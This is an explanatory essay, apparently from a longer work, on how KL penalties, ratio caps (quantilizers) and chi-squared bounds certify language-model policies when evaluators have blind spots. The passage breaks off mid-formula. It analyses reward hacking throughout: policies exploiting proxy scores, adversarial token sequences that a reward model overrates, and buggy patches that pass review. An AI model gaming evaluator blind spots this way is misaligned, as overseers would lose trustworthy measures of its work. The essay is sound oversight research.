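# Certifying a reference policy's true value when oversight is limited

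## Reference policies, proxy rewards and the circularity problem

A large language model takes in a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every output that might follow it. A rule of this kind is called a policy in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving scores. In the later stages of building a language model, developers often train it to score well on some measure of quality while keeping it close to a fixed earlier version of itself. The fixed version is the reference policy (many papers write "base policy"), and the trained model is the optimized policy. The measure of quality is imperfect, and developers rely on closeness to the reference policy to limit the damage its errors can cause.

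How far we can rely on that safeguard depends on what we know about the reference policy. A model that stays near its reference will probably keep the reference's good qualities, along with any hidden faults. Certifying a reference policy means establishing how good or harmful its own outputs are. This is difficult because the people and programs available to judge those outputs are the same ones whose mistakes made the safeguard necessary.

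### The training pipeline

In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later training stages, answered in two sentences and stopped.

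Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It continues the next-token training on a far smaller set of prompts with good answers, so that the model learns the question-and-answer format. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. It then scores new answers from the language model, and training shifts the language model's probabilities toward answers that score well. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early and much-copied version of this recipe, Lambert puts the fine-tuning set at roughly 10,000 examples, the reward model's prompts at 33,000 and the reinforcement learning prompts at 31,000. Recipes in 2026 use many more rounds and often include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program such as a set of unit tests supplies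 the score.

The reference is most often the fine-tuned model, though Lambert notes that it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Such a checkpoint has already been trained to raise an imperfect score, so flaws that the score did not penalize may be more common in it than in the fine-tuned model.

### True value, proxy reward and error

Suppose a company trains a model to write code, and a reviewer scores each patch from 0 to 10. One patch reads log files correctly. It is worth 8 to the company, and the reviewer gives it 8. Another patch looks just as clean and passes every test the reviewer runs, but it drops the last record whenever the file's length is an exact multiple of the read buffer's size. The company will lose data, so this patch is worth 2. The reviewer never tests a file of that length and gives this patch 8 too.

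The true value, V, is how good an output is by the standard the designers care about. The proxy reward, U, is the score that training uses in its place. The evaluator error, X, is the difference between them, so U = V + X in the notation of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The buggy patch scores 8 but is worth 2, so X is 6. X can also be negative, as when a correct but odd-looking patch worth 8 gets a 5. Training on U pushes the model toward the buggy patch as hard as toward the sound one. If the reviewer would pass this kind of bug in the thousandth patch as readily as in the first, the bug is a blind spot, and more samples will not reveal it.

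Scores from a reward model have another weakness as measures of true value. The usual training method, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and r is the reward model's score for an answer to prompt x. Only the difference between two scores enters. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, draws the consequence: adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt leaves the fit to the human comparisons unchanged. The zero point is arbitrary, prompt by prompt. A high average score for the reference therefore cannot establish that its outputs are good. At most it establishes that they beat the alternatives people saw, and this would hold even if every comparison were correct.

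### The penalty for leaving the reference

The standard training objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

E[U(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an output that π produces for it, and E is the average over both. The reference policy is π₀. The number β, always positive, sets the price of moving away from it: a large β holds the model close, a small one leaves it free to chase the score. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities over outputs that π produces:

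KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))].

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the reference writes a certain kind of patch 1% of the time, and the optimized policy writes it half the time and keeps all other outputs in the same relative proportions, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.50/0.99), or about 1.6 nats. A divergence that looks modest can therefore include a fiftyfold increase in one kind of output.

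Designers use the KL penalty to keep outputs fluent and varied and to guard against errors in the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or on a few that tie. The model then loses fluency and variety, and it would lose variety even if the score were perfect. Kwa and colleagues describe the penalty's main purpose as limiting the consequences of reward errors, by keeping the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 use a KL penalty. The penalty is less standard with verifiable rewards. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets its coefficient β to zero because earlier work had found that the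 penalty can do harm when the reward is exact.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much depends on the reference. The best policy multiplies each output's probability under π₀ by exp(U/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Two outputs with the same score therefore keep the relative odds they had under π₀, whatever the value of β. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) apply this known result to pass/fail scores. Among the outputs that pass, the share that are wrong is the same as under the reference.

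In the code reviewer example, suppose the reference policy responds to a prompt with a sound patch 60% of the time, a patch with the hidden bug 10% of the time, and a patch that the reviewer rejects 30% of the time. As β shrinks, the rejected patches disappear and the shares of the other two grow in proportion, to about 86% sound and 14% buggy. We need to know the 60% and the 10% separately to tell how good the optimized policy is, but the reviewer sees only their 70% total.

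Real training loosely follows this pattern. Li and colleagues used ordinary gradient steps to train a small network on single-digit multiplication, with a checker that accepted certain wrong answers. Wrong answers initially made up about 13% of accepted answers. Their share fell to 2.5% when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one of the 64 problems. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, with wide variation between runs, and a larger step size raised it by roughly another 60 points. The hidden share can therefore rise or fall during training, and a developer who cannot detect it in the reference policy will not detect the change.

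### What standard accounts assume

Most descriptions of the method assume that the reference is decent. Zhao writes that the penalty keeps the policy where language quality is "known to be reasonable". Lambert calls the reference the strong, general model from the previous stage. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the principle as staying close to a trusted policy, but object that an actual language model's reference only predicts what trusted people would do.

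People can tell whether a reference policy's language is reasonable by reading some outputs, because broken grammar and endless repetition are obvious. Zhao's remark covers only language quality. True value also depends on things the prose doesn't show, such as whether a patch loses data on certain files or a medical answer leaves out a dangerous interaction, and a fluent model can do badly on both. It is easy to call a reference "reasonable" because its language is good, and then to assume that its true value, which readers cannot check, is reasonable too.

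Practical advice on evaluation does not solve this problem. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns against judging a system only by the reward model that trained it, and recommends fresh human preferences, other reward models, adversarial prompts or factual checks. The warning is sound, but fresh preferences come from people with much the same limits as those who supplied the old ones, and other reward models learn from similar people. Only the factual checks clearly add a different kind of evidence.

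Most developers therefore have only an impression that their reference policy is good, based on months of use, good benchmark results and the fact that nobody has found anything terrible. A certificate is stricter. It states a bound on true value or harm, together with the confidence level and assumptions behind that bound. A developer who says "We read 200 outputs and they seemed fine" is reporting an impression, but the same 200 outputs can support a certificate: "At most 1.5% of outputs on these prompts are harmful, with 95% confidence, provided that the 200 were a random sample and the readers would have recognized every harmful one." The difference is that the certificate states its assumptions, so someone can examine them and may find that they are false.

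*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked-out guarantee. The method takes outputs from a safe starting policy, labelled by whether they broke a rule, and reweights each one by how much likelier the new policy makes it. It then looks for the loosest ratio cap, a limit on how many times likelier any output may become, that keeps the reweighted violation rate within a user-chosen tolerance α. The theorem bounds the expected loss by α plus a term for the instability of the procedure. This guarantee holds on average over repeated draws of the data, which is weaker than a bound that holds with a stated probability. The theorem's first assumption is that the starting policy's true risk is already at most α.

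Prinster and colleagues consider that assumption milder than it looks because a user who knows little can set α loosely, though they accept that a looser α gives a weaker guarantee. The method also needs a correct record of violations. In their test on synthetic sequence design, the record is correct because a mathematical function determines whether each sequence is feasible. Without the control, the rate of infeasible sequences soon passed 80%. If the code reviewer replaced that function, the calculation would be the same, but the result would bound only the violations that the reviewer notices.

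### The argument in four steps

The problem can now take the form of a short argument.

1. Designers distrust the proxy reward because the evaluators behind it miss some flaws.
2. A bound on the distance from the reference converts knowledge of the reference into knowledge of the optimized policy. It creates no knowledge of its own.
3. Knowledge of the reference comes from evaluating its outputs.
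4. The evaluators available for that work are the evaluators of step 1, and they miss the same flaws.

If all four conditions hold, the bound gives no assurance about the flaws that made it necessary. Distance bounds vary considerably in what information they require about the reference policy and how strong a guarantee they provide, but they all require some information about it.

The usual rationale for the penalty suggests a reply to step 4, which is that evaluators may be accurate enough on ordinary outputs, like those from the reference, and err mainly on the strange ones that optimization produces. The same reviewer could then judge the reference fairly even if training against their judgments would give bad results. This reply is right about one source of error. A reward model has to extrapolate when it scores outputs unlike any that people labeled, and staying near the reference reduces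 the need to do so. But staying near the reference does not correct mistakes that were already in the labels. Bista mentions labelers who reward a confident answer that happens to be wrong, and they will do so whether the answer comes from the reference or from the optimized policy. The circularity therefore concerns misjudgments of ordinary outputs and does not include a reward model's overrating of odd strings of tokens.

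Five proposals would break the argument at different points. No one disputes step 2. A developer can avoid it by setting β to zero, but that removes the safeguard.

Trusted labels are verdicts that everyone concerned will treat as true, usually because experts have spent far longer on each output than is practical during training. Collecting them for a small sample contradicts the claim in step 4 that only the original evaluators are available. Comparing several judges keeps the original evaluators but contradicts the rest of that step, because the pattern of their disagreements might reveal errors that each judge misses alone, even without trusted labels. A third approach gives evaluators assistance, such as critiques written by a model, a debate between two models, or readings of a model's internal activity, in the hope that they will catch errors they missed without it.

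Checkable outcomes can remove step 1. If a program or later events show whether an output was good, and soon enough to serve as the reward, there may be little left to distrust. If the answer arrives too late or costs too much for training, it may still come in time to audit the reference, in which case step 4 fails. Relying on the human record means rejecting step 3. The reference learned by imitating people, so if people have hardly ever done a certain harmful thing, that rarity might carry over to the reference without anyone having to grade its outputs.

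## What each distance bound needs to know about the reference

A distance bound permits any policy close enough to the reference, and a certificate has to hold for the worst of these policies. To find that worst case, a developer needs to know something about how good or harmful the reference's outputs are. Depending on how the bound measures distance, this may be a rate of harm, an average cost, the size of the rarest costs, or the correlation between the proxy reward and true value.

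### KL divergence and the rate of harm

Suppose first that every output is either harmful or harmless. Let p₀ be the share of the reference's outputs that are harmful, and p the share for the optimized policy. Sorting outputs into two classes discards detail about how the policies differ and can never add any. The divergence between the two sets of shares is therefore at most the divergence between the policies themselves, a fact that statisticians call the data processing inequality. If training keeps KL(π ‖ π₀) at or below K nats, then

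kl(p, p₀) = p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀)) ≤ K.

The largest p that satisfies this inequality is the certified rate of harm. A developer can estimate K without judging any outputs, because the two models supply the probabilities. But to find p₀, someone has to know which of the reference's outputs are harmful.

If a reference does harm once in a million outputs, the inequality with K = 10 nats permits a harm rate of about 0.76. The permitted rate is this high because divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a one-in-a-million event certain takes only ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. With K = 0.1 the permitted rate is about 0.012, still a 12,000-fold increase. A policy can reach either rate by raising the probability of all harmful outputs by one common factor and lowering that of all harmless ones by another, which uses exactly the divergence in the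 formula. Training will move the policy in that direction if the proxy reward favors the harmful outputs, and the bound doesn't show whether it does.

The inequality also shows how precisely someone must know p₀. Certifying a harm rate of at most 1% with K = 0.1 requires the reference's rate to be below about 1.7 in ten million. With K = 10, it must be below about 10⁻⁴³⁷, which no sample of outputs could establish.

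A divergence that averages 0.1 nats over all prompts could be 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. The harm rate on those prompts could then be 76%, even though the overall harm rate stays under 1.2%. Bounding the harm rate for a particular kind of request, such as questions about drug doses, therefore requires both K and p₀ for those requests alone.

### KL divergence and average cost

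Harms also differ in size. Let C be the cost of an output, meaning the amount by which its true value falls short of some acceptable level, or zero if it doesn't fall short. A result named after the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan bounds the average cost. For any positive number t,

E_π[C] ≤ (K + ln E_π₀[exp(tC)]) / t.

The proof takes a few lines. Build a third policy, ν, by multiplying each output's probability under the reference by exp(tC) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Writing out the definition of divergence gives

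KL(π ‖ ν) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − t E_π[C] + ln E_π₀[exp(tC)].

A divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero, and rearranging this inequality gives the bound. The developer can then choose the t that makes the bound smallest. When C is always 0 or 1, the best choice of t gives the harm-rate inequality above.

This bound needs the exponential moment of cost under the reference, E_π₀[exp(tC)], in which large costs count exponentially more than small ones. The average cost is not enough. Suppose one reference produces an output of cost 1 once in a thousand, and another produces an output of cost 1,000 once in a million. Both have an average cost of 0.001. But a policy within K = 0.1 of the first reference can have an average cost of about 0.04, while one within the same distance of the second can have an average cost of about 12. An auditor who reads 10,000 outputs from each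 would expect to see about ten failures from the first reference, but would have a 99% chance of seeing none from the second.

If costs or values are well behaved, a single number can replace the exponential moment. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, treats rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the reference, which means that extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution whose standard deviation is σ. The average reward then changes by at most

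√(2σ²K).

For sub-gamma tails, which are somewhat heavier, the limit has an extra term proportional to K. If the reward lies within a range of width B, setting σ = B/2 gives a limit of B√(K/2). On a ten-point scale, the limit is 2.2 points at K = 0.1 and the full ten points at K = 2, where the bound no longer rules anything out.

Mroueh derived these formulas to explain why the reward gained in training tends to grow with the square root of the divergence, so he treats them mainly as upper bounds on improvement. They limit a fall equally well, provided that σ describes true value. He points out that this condition is hard to meet, because a developer may know the tails of the proxy reward but has no access to those of the "golden" reward that it approximates. For one method, he assumes that the two rewards differ by at most ε on every output. Gains in the proxy then carry over to the golden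 reward, less an error term proportional to ε. But a blind spot is a place where the two rewards differ widely, so assuming a small ε excludes the flaws that a certificate is supposed to cover.

### When rare errors are extreme

If a quantity X has a heavy tail, its exponential moment E[exp(tX)] is infinite for every positive t, and the Donsker–Varadhan bound gives no limit. Kwa and colleagues define a tail as heavy if exp(tx) · Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive t. This means the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

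Kwa and colleagues proved that this failure is a property of KL divergence itself, so a better proof can't remove it. If the proxy reward U has a heavy tail under the reference, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They construct such a policy by choosing a threshold t, raising the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t for a constant c, and otherwise keeping relative probabilities unchanged. Those outputs score at least t, so they add about c to the average. The divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln(c / (t · Pr(U > t))), which goes to zero as t grows, because under a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

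For example, suppose the chance that a reference output scores above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Scores above a million then occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 outputs has an average score about 15 points higher than the reference, at a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a score above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same 15-point increase would require a divergence of at least 12 nats.

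When the heavy tail comes from the evaluator error and not from true value, those 15 points bring no gain in true value. A policy can then have an enormous score and a true value no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Despite the name, if true value has a light tail, a small divergence keeps its average near the reference's, so the developer loses an improvement but avoids a disaster. The dangerous case for a certificate is a heavy tail in the cost C, because the same construction then applies to harm, and a policy at almost no distance from the reference can have an unlimited average cost.

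Kwa and colleagues also proved that if true value and error are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit. This result can fail without independence. In their counterexample, true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exact for outputs whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs inside it. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value. But nearly all of the very highest scores belong to outputs in that range with large positive errors, so selecting ever higher scores brings average true value back to 0.

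To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, though another test was consistent with a light tail. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama was so unlikely to write it that a policy using it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from Llama, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. They did not search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and both models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

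These measurements are of U, the score, but the theorem depends on the tail of X, the error, which nobody can observe without knowing V, the true value. Kwa and colleagues take a light tail in U as strong evidence of a light tail in X. They accept that X and V could both have heavy tails that cancel in their sum, U, but call this unusual and don't expect it in practice.

That seems right for ordinary noise, but a blind spot produces exactly this cancellation. Suppose a reviewer gives a patch 8 out of 10, and the patch will one day destroy a company's records, a harm equivalent to a million points. Then the true value V is about −1,000,000, the error X is about +1,000,000, and the score U is 8. The scores stay between 0 and 10 however many such patches there are and however large the losses, so their distribution looks light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues mention clipping the reward to a fixed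 range as a way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. Clipping stops the policy from chasing extreme scores, but it doesn't limit the size of harms that the score never registered. The tail of the harm is therefore unknown, in addition to its rate and average.

### Ratio caps and the quantilizer

A ratio cap, which limits how many times likelier any output may become, removes the need to know the tail. If the cap is 1/q, for some q between 0 and 1, each term in the average cost can grow by at most that factor, so

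E_π[C] ≤ E_π₀[C] / q.

The bound requires only that costs are never negative and that someone knows the reference's average cost. With a cap of 100, a harm rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in 10,000. The reference with frequent small failures and the one with rare large failures now get the same certificate, an average cost of at most 0.1, because their average costs are the same.

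The best-known use of this idea is the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. A quantilizer ranks the reference's outputs by proxy reward and draws at random from the top fraction q, keeping the reference's relative probabilities within it. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, drawing from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm on average as the reference, and drawing from the top 1% does at most a hundred times as much. Taylor considered people a possible source of the reference distribution, since actions that people often take are unlikely to be bizarre.

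Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, spells out what the guarantee assumes. He splits true performance into the explicit reward and an unknown implicit reward, which in the notation used here is V − U, or −X. Suppose that the implicit reward averages at least −k under the reference, and never exceeds c on any output. Then

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

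The number k is the average evaluator error, meaning how far the proxy overrates the reference's outputs on average, and estimating it requires measuring true value. The number c is a limit on how far the proxy may underrate any output. This limit matters because underrated outputs can offset overrated ones in the average. Suppose half of the reference's outputs are 10 points better than their proxy scores and half are 10 points worse. Then k = 0, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could still select only the overrated half and lose 10 points, which is exactly the loss the formula allows. Carey proves that if the implicit reward has no upper limit, every policy other than the reference itself can do arbitrarily badly.

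Papers in this literature state the input openly but do not usually supply it. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends the idea from single choices to sequences of decisions, assumes an unknown, non-negative cost whose average under the reference is at most 1. That limit is as much a choice of units as a finding. It simplifies the mathematics, but somebody must still establish what a cost of 1 amounts to in lost data or injured patients.

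A cap is also hard to impose exactly. Carey trained approximate quantilizers on human play in three simple games, each with a reward that players could exploit. In a pinball game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers achieved better true performance than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation of the human players only in a hopping robot game, and only at q = 0.01. In the pinball game, the only one where the theory gave a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey names two gaps between theory and practice. The system saw only a sample of human play, and a network trained on the best-scoring part of that sample only approximates the true quantilizer. Anyone who cites a cap of 100 in a certificate therefore has to show that the trained model respects it.

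Repetition also weakens caps. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and one reason is that the factors allowed at each step multiply. If a model may make each token at most 1.1 times as likely as under the reference, a 200-token answer can become 1.1²⁰⁰, or almost 200 million, times as likely. The cap has to apply to whole outputs, or to whole tasks if an agent takes many steps.

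A strict cap also limits good outputs. With a cap of 100, a policy can produce a brilliant solution that the reference finds once in a million attempts at most once in 10,000 attempts. The reference therefore has to be fairly capable already for the capped policy to be of much use.

### Chi-squared divergence and correlation

Chi-squared divergence lies between the other two in strictness. It is the average probability ratio under the optimized policy, minus one:

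χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] − 1.

Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself rather than its logarithm, so large increases count for far more. In the earlier example, where one kind of patch rises from 1% of outputs to 50%, the KL divergence is only 1.6 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 24.

The basic bound, which comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, is that the average of any quantity changes by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference. To bound the cost, the developer therefore needs its average and variance under the reference, which is more than a ratio cap requires but less than the exponential moment that KL requires.

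One optimized policy can serve to compare all three distances. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n outputs from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Mroueh shows, under fairly mild assumptions, that its KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n and its chi-squared divergence at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Its ratio cap is n, because an output can win only if it appears among the n draws. For n = 100 and a reference that does harm once in a million outputs, the certificates are:

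| Distance | Size for best-of-100 | Harm rate it permits |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | at most 3.6 nats | about 31% |
| Chi-squared divergence | at most 49 | about 0.7% |
| Ratio cap | 100 | 0.01% |

The policy is the same in every row, and its real harm rate is at most 0.01%. A developer who records only the KL divergence can't certify a harm rate near that low.

So far the proxy reward has played no part in the chi-squared bound. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, bring it in. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with true reward, over what the reference does, is r, with r greater than zero. Let g be the gain in average proxy reward over the reference, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference. Their Theorem 5.1 states that the gain in average true value, measured in its own standard deviations, is at least

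(1/r) · (g − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

To prove it, rescale U and V so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and consider U − rV. Its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average of U − rV can rise by at most √((1 − r²) χ²) when the policy changes. The average of U rises by g, so the average of rV must rise by at least g − √((1 − r²) χ²), and dividing by r gives the theorem. The theorem requires that the optimized policy never does anything to which the reference gives zero probability.

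Suppose training has raised the proxy reward by 0.9 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 1. A developer who believes the correlation r is 0.6 calculates (0.9 − 0.8)/0.6 and certifies a gain of about 0.17 standard deviations in true value. If r is really 0.3, the formula gives (0.9 − 0.954)/0.3, which allows a loss of about 0.18. The result changes sign at r = 0.44. The developer can measure the proxy gain and the divergence, which are the same in both cases, but calculating r requires the true value of the reference's outputs.

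Laidlaw and colleagues had true rewards because they tested the idea in settings that define them by construction. In a traffic simulator, the true reward was commuting time and the proxy was average speed. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the true reward was a standard measure of health risk and the proxy was mainly the price of insulin. For language models, they used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the true reward and one with 70 million as the proxy. The larger model was itself a proxy, though a better one, and they did not train a policy on its scores for comparison because they found that with enough optimization a policy could exploit those too.

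The experiments show that the choice of distance matters. On the larger reward model's scale, the language-model reference scored 16.37. Training on the proxy scored 9.16 with no penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. In the diabetes simulator, the reference scored −72.6 thousand, unpenalized training −599 thousand, and the best chi-squared variant −47.6 thousand. But these figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the team chose by looking at the true reward. A developer without access to the true reward couldn't have made that choice, so the results show what a well-set penalty can achieve but don't tell such a developer how to set it.

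A lemma in the same paper gives a lower bound on r, but applying it requires knowing a learned reward's error relative to true reward. If the mean squared error on the reference's outputs is at most a fraction ε of the variance of true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε. Reward models learn from samples of the reference's outputs, and developers routinely measure their error on held-out samples, but they measure it against the labels. If a model's mean squared error is 10% of the variance in a reviewer's scores, its correlation with those scores is at least 0.9, but its correlation with true value also depends on how often the reviewer is wrong.

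Rare harms can make an estimate of the correlation wrong even when every sampled output is judged perfectly. Suppose that ordinary differences in quality have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy. Suppose also that a catastrophe occurs once in a million outputs, lowers true value by 1,000 points and does not affect the proxy score. The variance of true value rises to 2, and the correlation falls to 0.6/√2, or 0.42, which is below the 0.44 at which the certified gain disappears. A developer with 10,000 perfectly judged outputs would most likely see no catastrophe and would report 0.6.

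Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition and ask for the best possible guarantee. Their method trains the policy against the worst of all the true rewards that have correlation r with the given proxy. The worst case has a formula. In standard deviations of true value, the change is at least

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

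True value splits into a part that follows the proxy, with weight r, and a part unrelated to it, with weight √(1 − r²). The policy's shift away from the reference splits in the same way, into a movement g along the proxy and a remainder of size √(χ² − g²). In the worst case, the unrelated part of true value points directly against this remainder.

In the running example, the newer formula gives a gain of 0.19 at r = 0.6 and a loss of 0.15 at r = 0.3, both slightly better than the earlier formula. The difference grows as the correlation weakens, and at r = 0.1 the earlier formula allows a loss of 0.95 while the newer one allows only 0.34. But both change sign at r = √(1 − g²/χ²), so the newer formula doesn't lower the correlation needed to certify a gain.

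Liu and colleagues write that r may be known only approximately and that there is no principled way to choose it. In each test environment, they tried several values of r and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. They chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for the diabetes patients. This procedure doesn't use the true reward, but it selects a training setting and doesn't measure the real correlation. They also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and headway. It performed well when the features were the right ones and worse when the evaluation used features missing from training.

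For agents that act over many steps, the divergence has to cover both the situations the policy reaches and the actions it chooses in them. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step drove glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing only the difference in actions can't guarantee an improvement in general. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of divergence are the same. An agent's developer has to estimate the broader divergence with a separate network. Liu and colleagues found that this network was undertrained in the original method, so policies still reached situations the reference rarely met.

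### Relative and absolute certificates

Some of these bounds are relative and limit how much worse the optimized policy can be than the reference. For example, one might certify that average true value falls by at most 0.2 points. Others limit how bad the policy can be in absolute terms, and might certify that at most one output in 10,000 is harmful.

The correlation bounds certify only how much the optimized policy gains over the reference. If every output were worth 5 points less than anyone thought, the correlation r and the standard deviations would stay the same, and so would the certified gain. A good reference and a terrible one can therefore get the same certified gain. The gain is measured in standard deviations of true value, so converting it to points requires knowing that standard deviation. Laidlaw and colleagues add a corollary that limits how far the optimized policy can be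 from the best possible policy, but it assumes we already know a limit on how far the reference is from it.

Some relative certificates require no judgment of outputs. A rate of harm always lies between 0 and 1, so the bound for a limited range applies with B = 1, and the rate can rise by at most √(K/2). At K = 0.1 that is 22 percentage points. This holds for any reference, but it is of little use against rare harms. Knowing that the reference's rate is one in a million lowers the limit to 1.2% at the same K. Without that knowledge, holding the rise to a tenth of a percentage point would require a K of two millionths of a nat, which leaves almost no room for training. A ratio cap of 100 likewise guarantees, without any measurement, that average harm increases at most a hundredfold, but how useful that is depends on the reference's own average harm.

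With true value on a ten-point scale, the corresponding limit is the fall of 2.2 points already calculated for K = 0.1. Choosing the scale's range involves a judgment. Setting the bottom at 0 assumes that no output is worse than that, but a patch that destroys a company's records may be far worse than the lowest score on the reviewer's form can express.

A relative certificate is enough when the decision is a comparison. If a hospital already uses the reference model to draft letters and accepts its failures, a small, guaranteed limit on how much worse the optimized version can be may settle whether to switch. The hospital still needs a reason to accept those failures, such as a person checking each letter, but the developer of the new version doesn't have to establish it again. The certificate is no longer enough if the new model will write prescriptions instead of letters, or handle a thousand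 times as many patients, since the same rate of harm would then cause a thousand times as many injuries.

The guarantee from a ratio cap also weakens with each round of training if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. Three rounds with a cap of 100 allow an output's probability to rise a millionfold over the first reference, so a harm that began in one output in a million could then appear in every output.

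## What the same evaluators can and cannot show about the reference

The bounds require a harm rate, an average cost or a correlation, each measured on the reference's own outputs. The obvious way to estimate one is to have the existing evaluators score a large sample of those outputs. What their scores can show depends on whether their errors are random or biased in one direction.

### Noise, bias and sample size

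As evaluators score more of the reference's outputs, the average score approaches

E[U] = E[V] + E[X].

Random errors cancel in the average, so the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but the average error E[X], or bias, stays the same however large the sample.

In the code reviewer example, a patch with the hidden bug is worth 2 but scores 8, and such patches make up 10% of the reference's output. If the reviewer judges everything else correctly, the average score is 0.6 points too high. If patch scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin of error for the average is about 0.4 points with 100 patches and 0.04 with 10,000. Beyond about 43 patches, the margin is smaller than the bias, and sampling more patches narrows the margin without reducing the bias.

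Repeating the evaluation doesn't reveal bias either, because an evaluator with little noise can still have a large bias. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which a model could change an airline's or a shop's records, and had a language model judge each conversation twice. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final records with a prescribed result, on only 56.2% of conversations. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review 20 code patches a second time, and none of its verdicts changed.

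### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose evaluators read a very large sample from the reference, approve 90% of it and reject the other 10% as harmful. In world A, they are right every time, so the harm rate is 10%. In world B, they are right about the rejected outputs, but a tenth of the approved ones have a harmful flaw that they cannot see, so the harm rate is 10% + 9% = 19%. The evaluators give the same verdicts, scores and comments in both worlds, because the worlds differ only in those unseen flaws.

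With a ratio cap of 5, the certified harm rate is 50% in world A and 95% in world B. Neither certificate is very useful, but the worlds differ more in practice than in these rates. Training on the evaluators' approval tends to remove the outputs they reject, which would leave the policy in world A almost harmless. In world B, outputs with hidden flaws score as well as sound ones, and their share can rise from 9% to 45% under the cap.

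An equation that Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, use for model judges explains why the data can't separate the two worlds. If g is the share of outputs that are good, s the share of good outputs that the evaluator approves, and f the false positive rate, then the approval rate is

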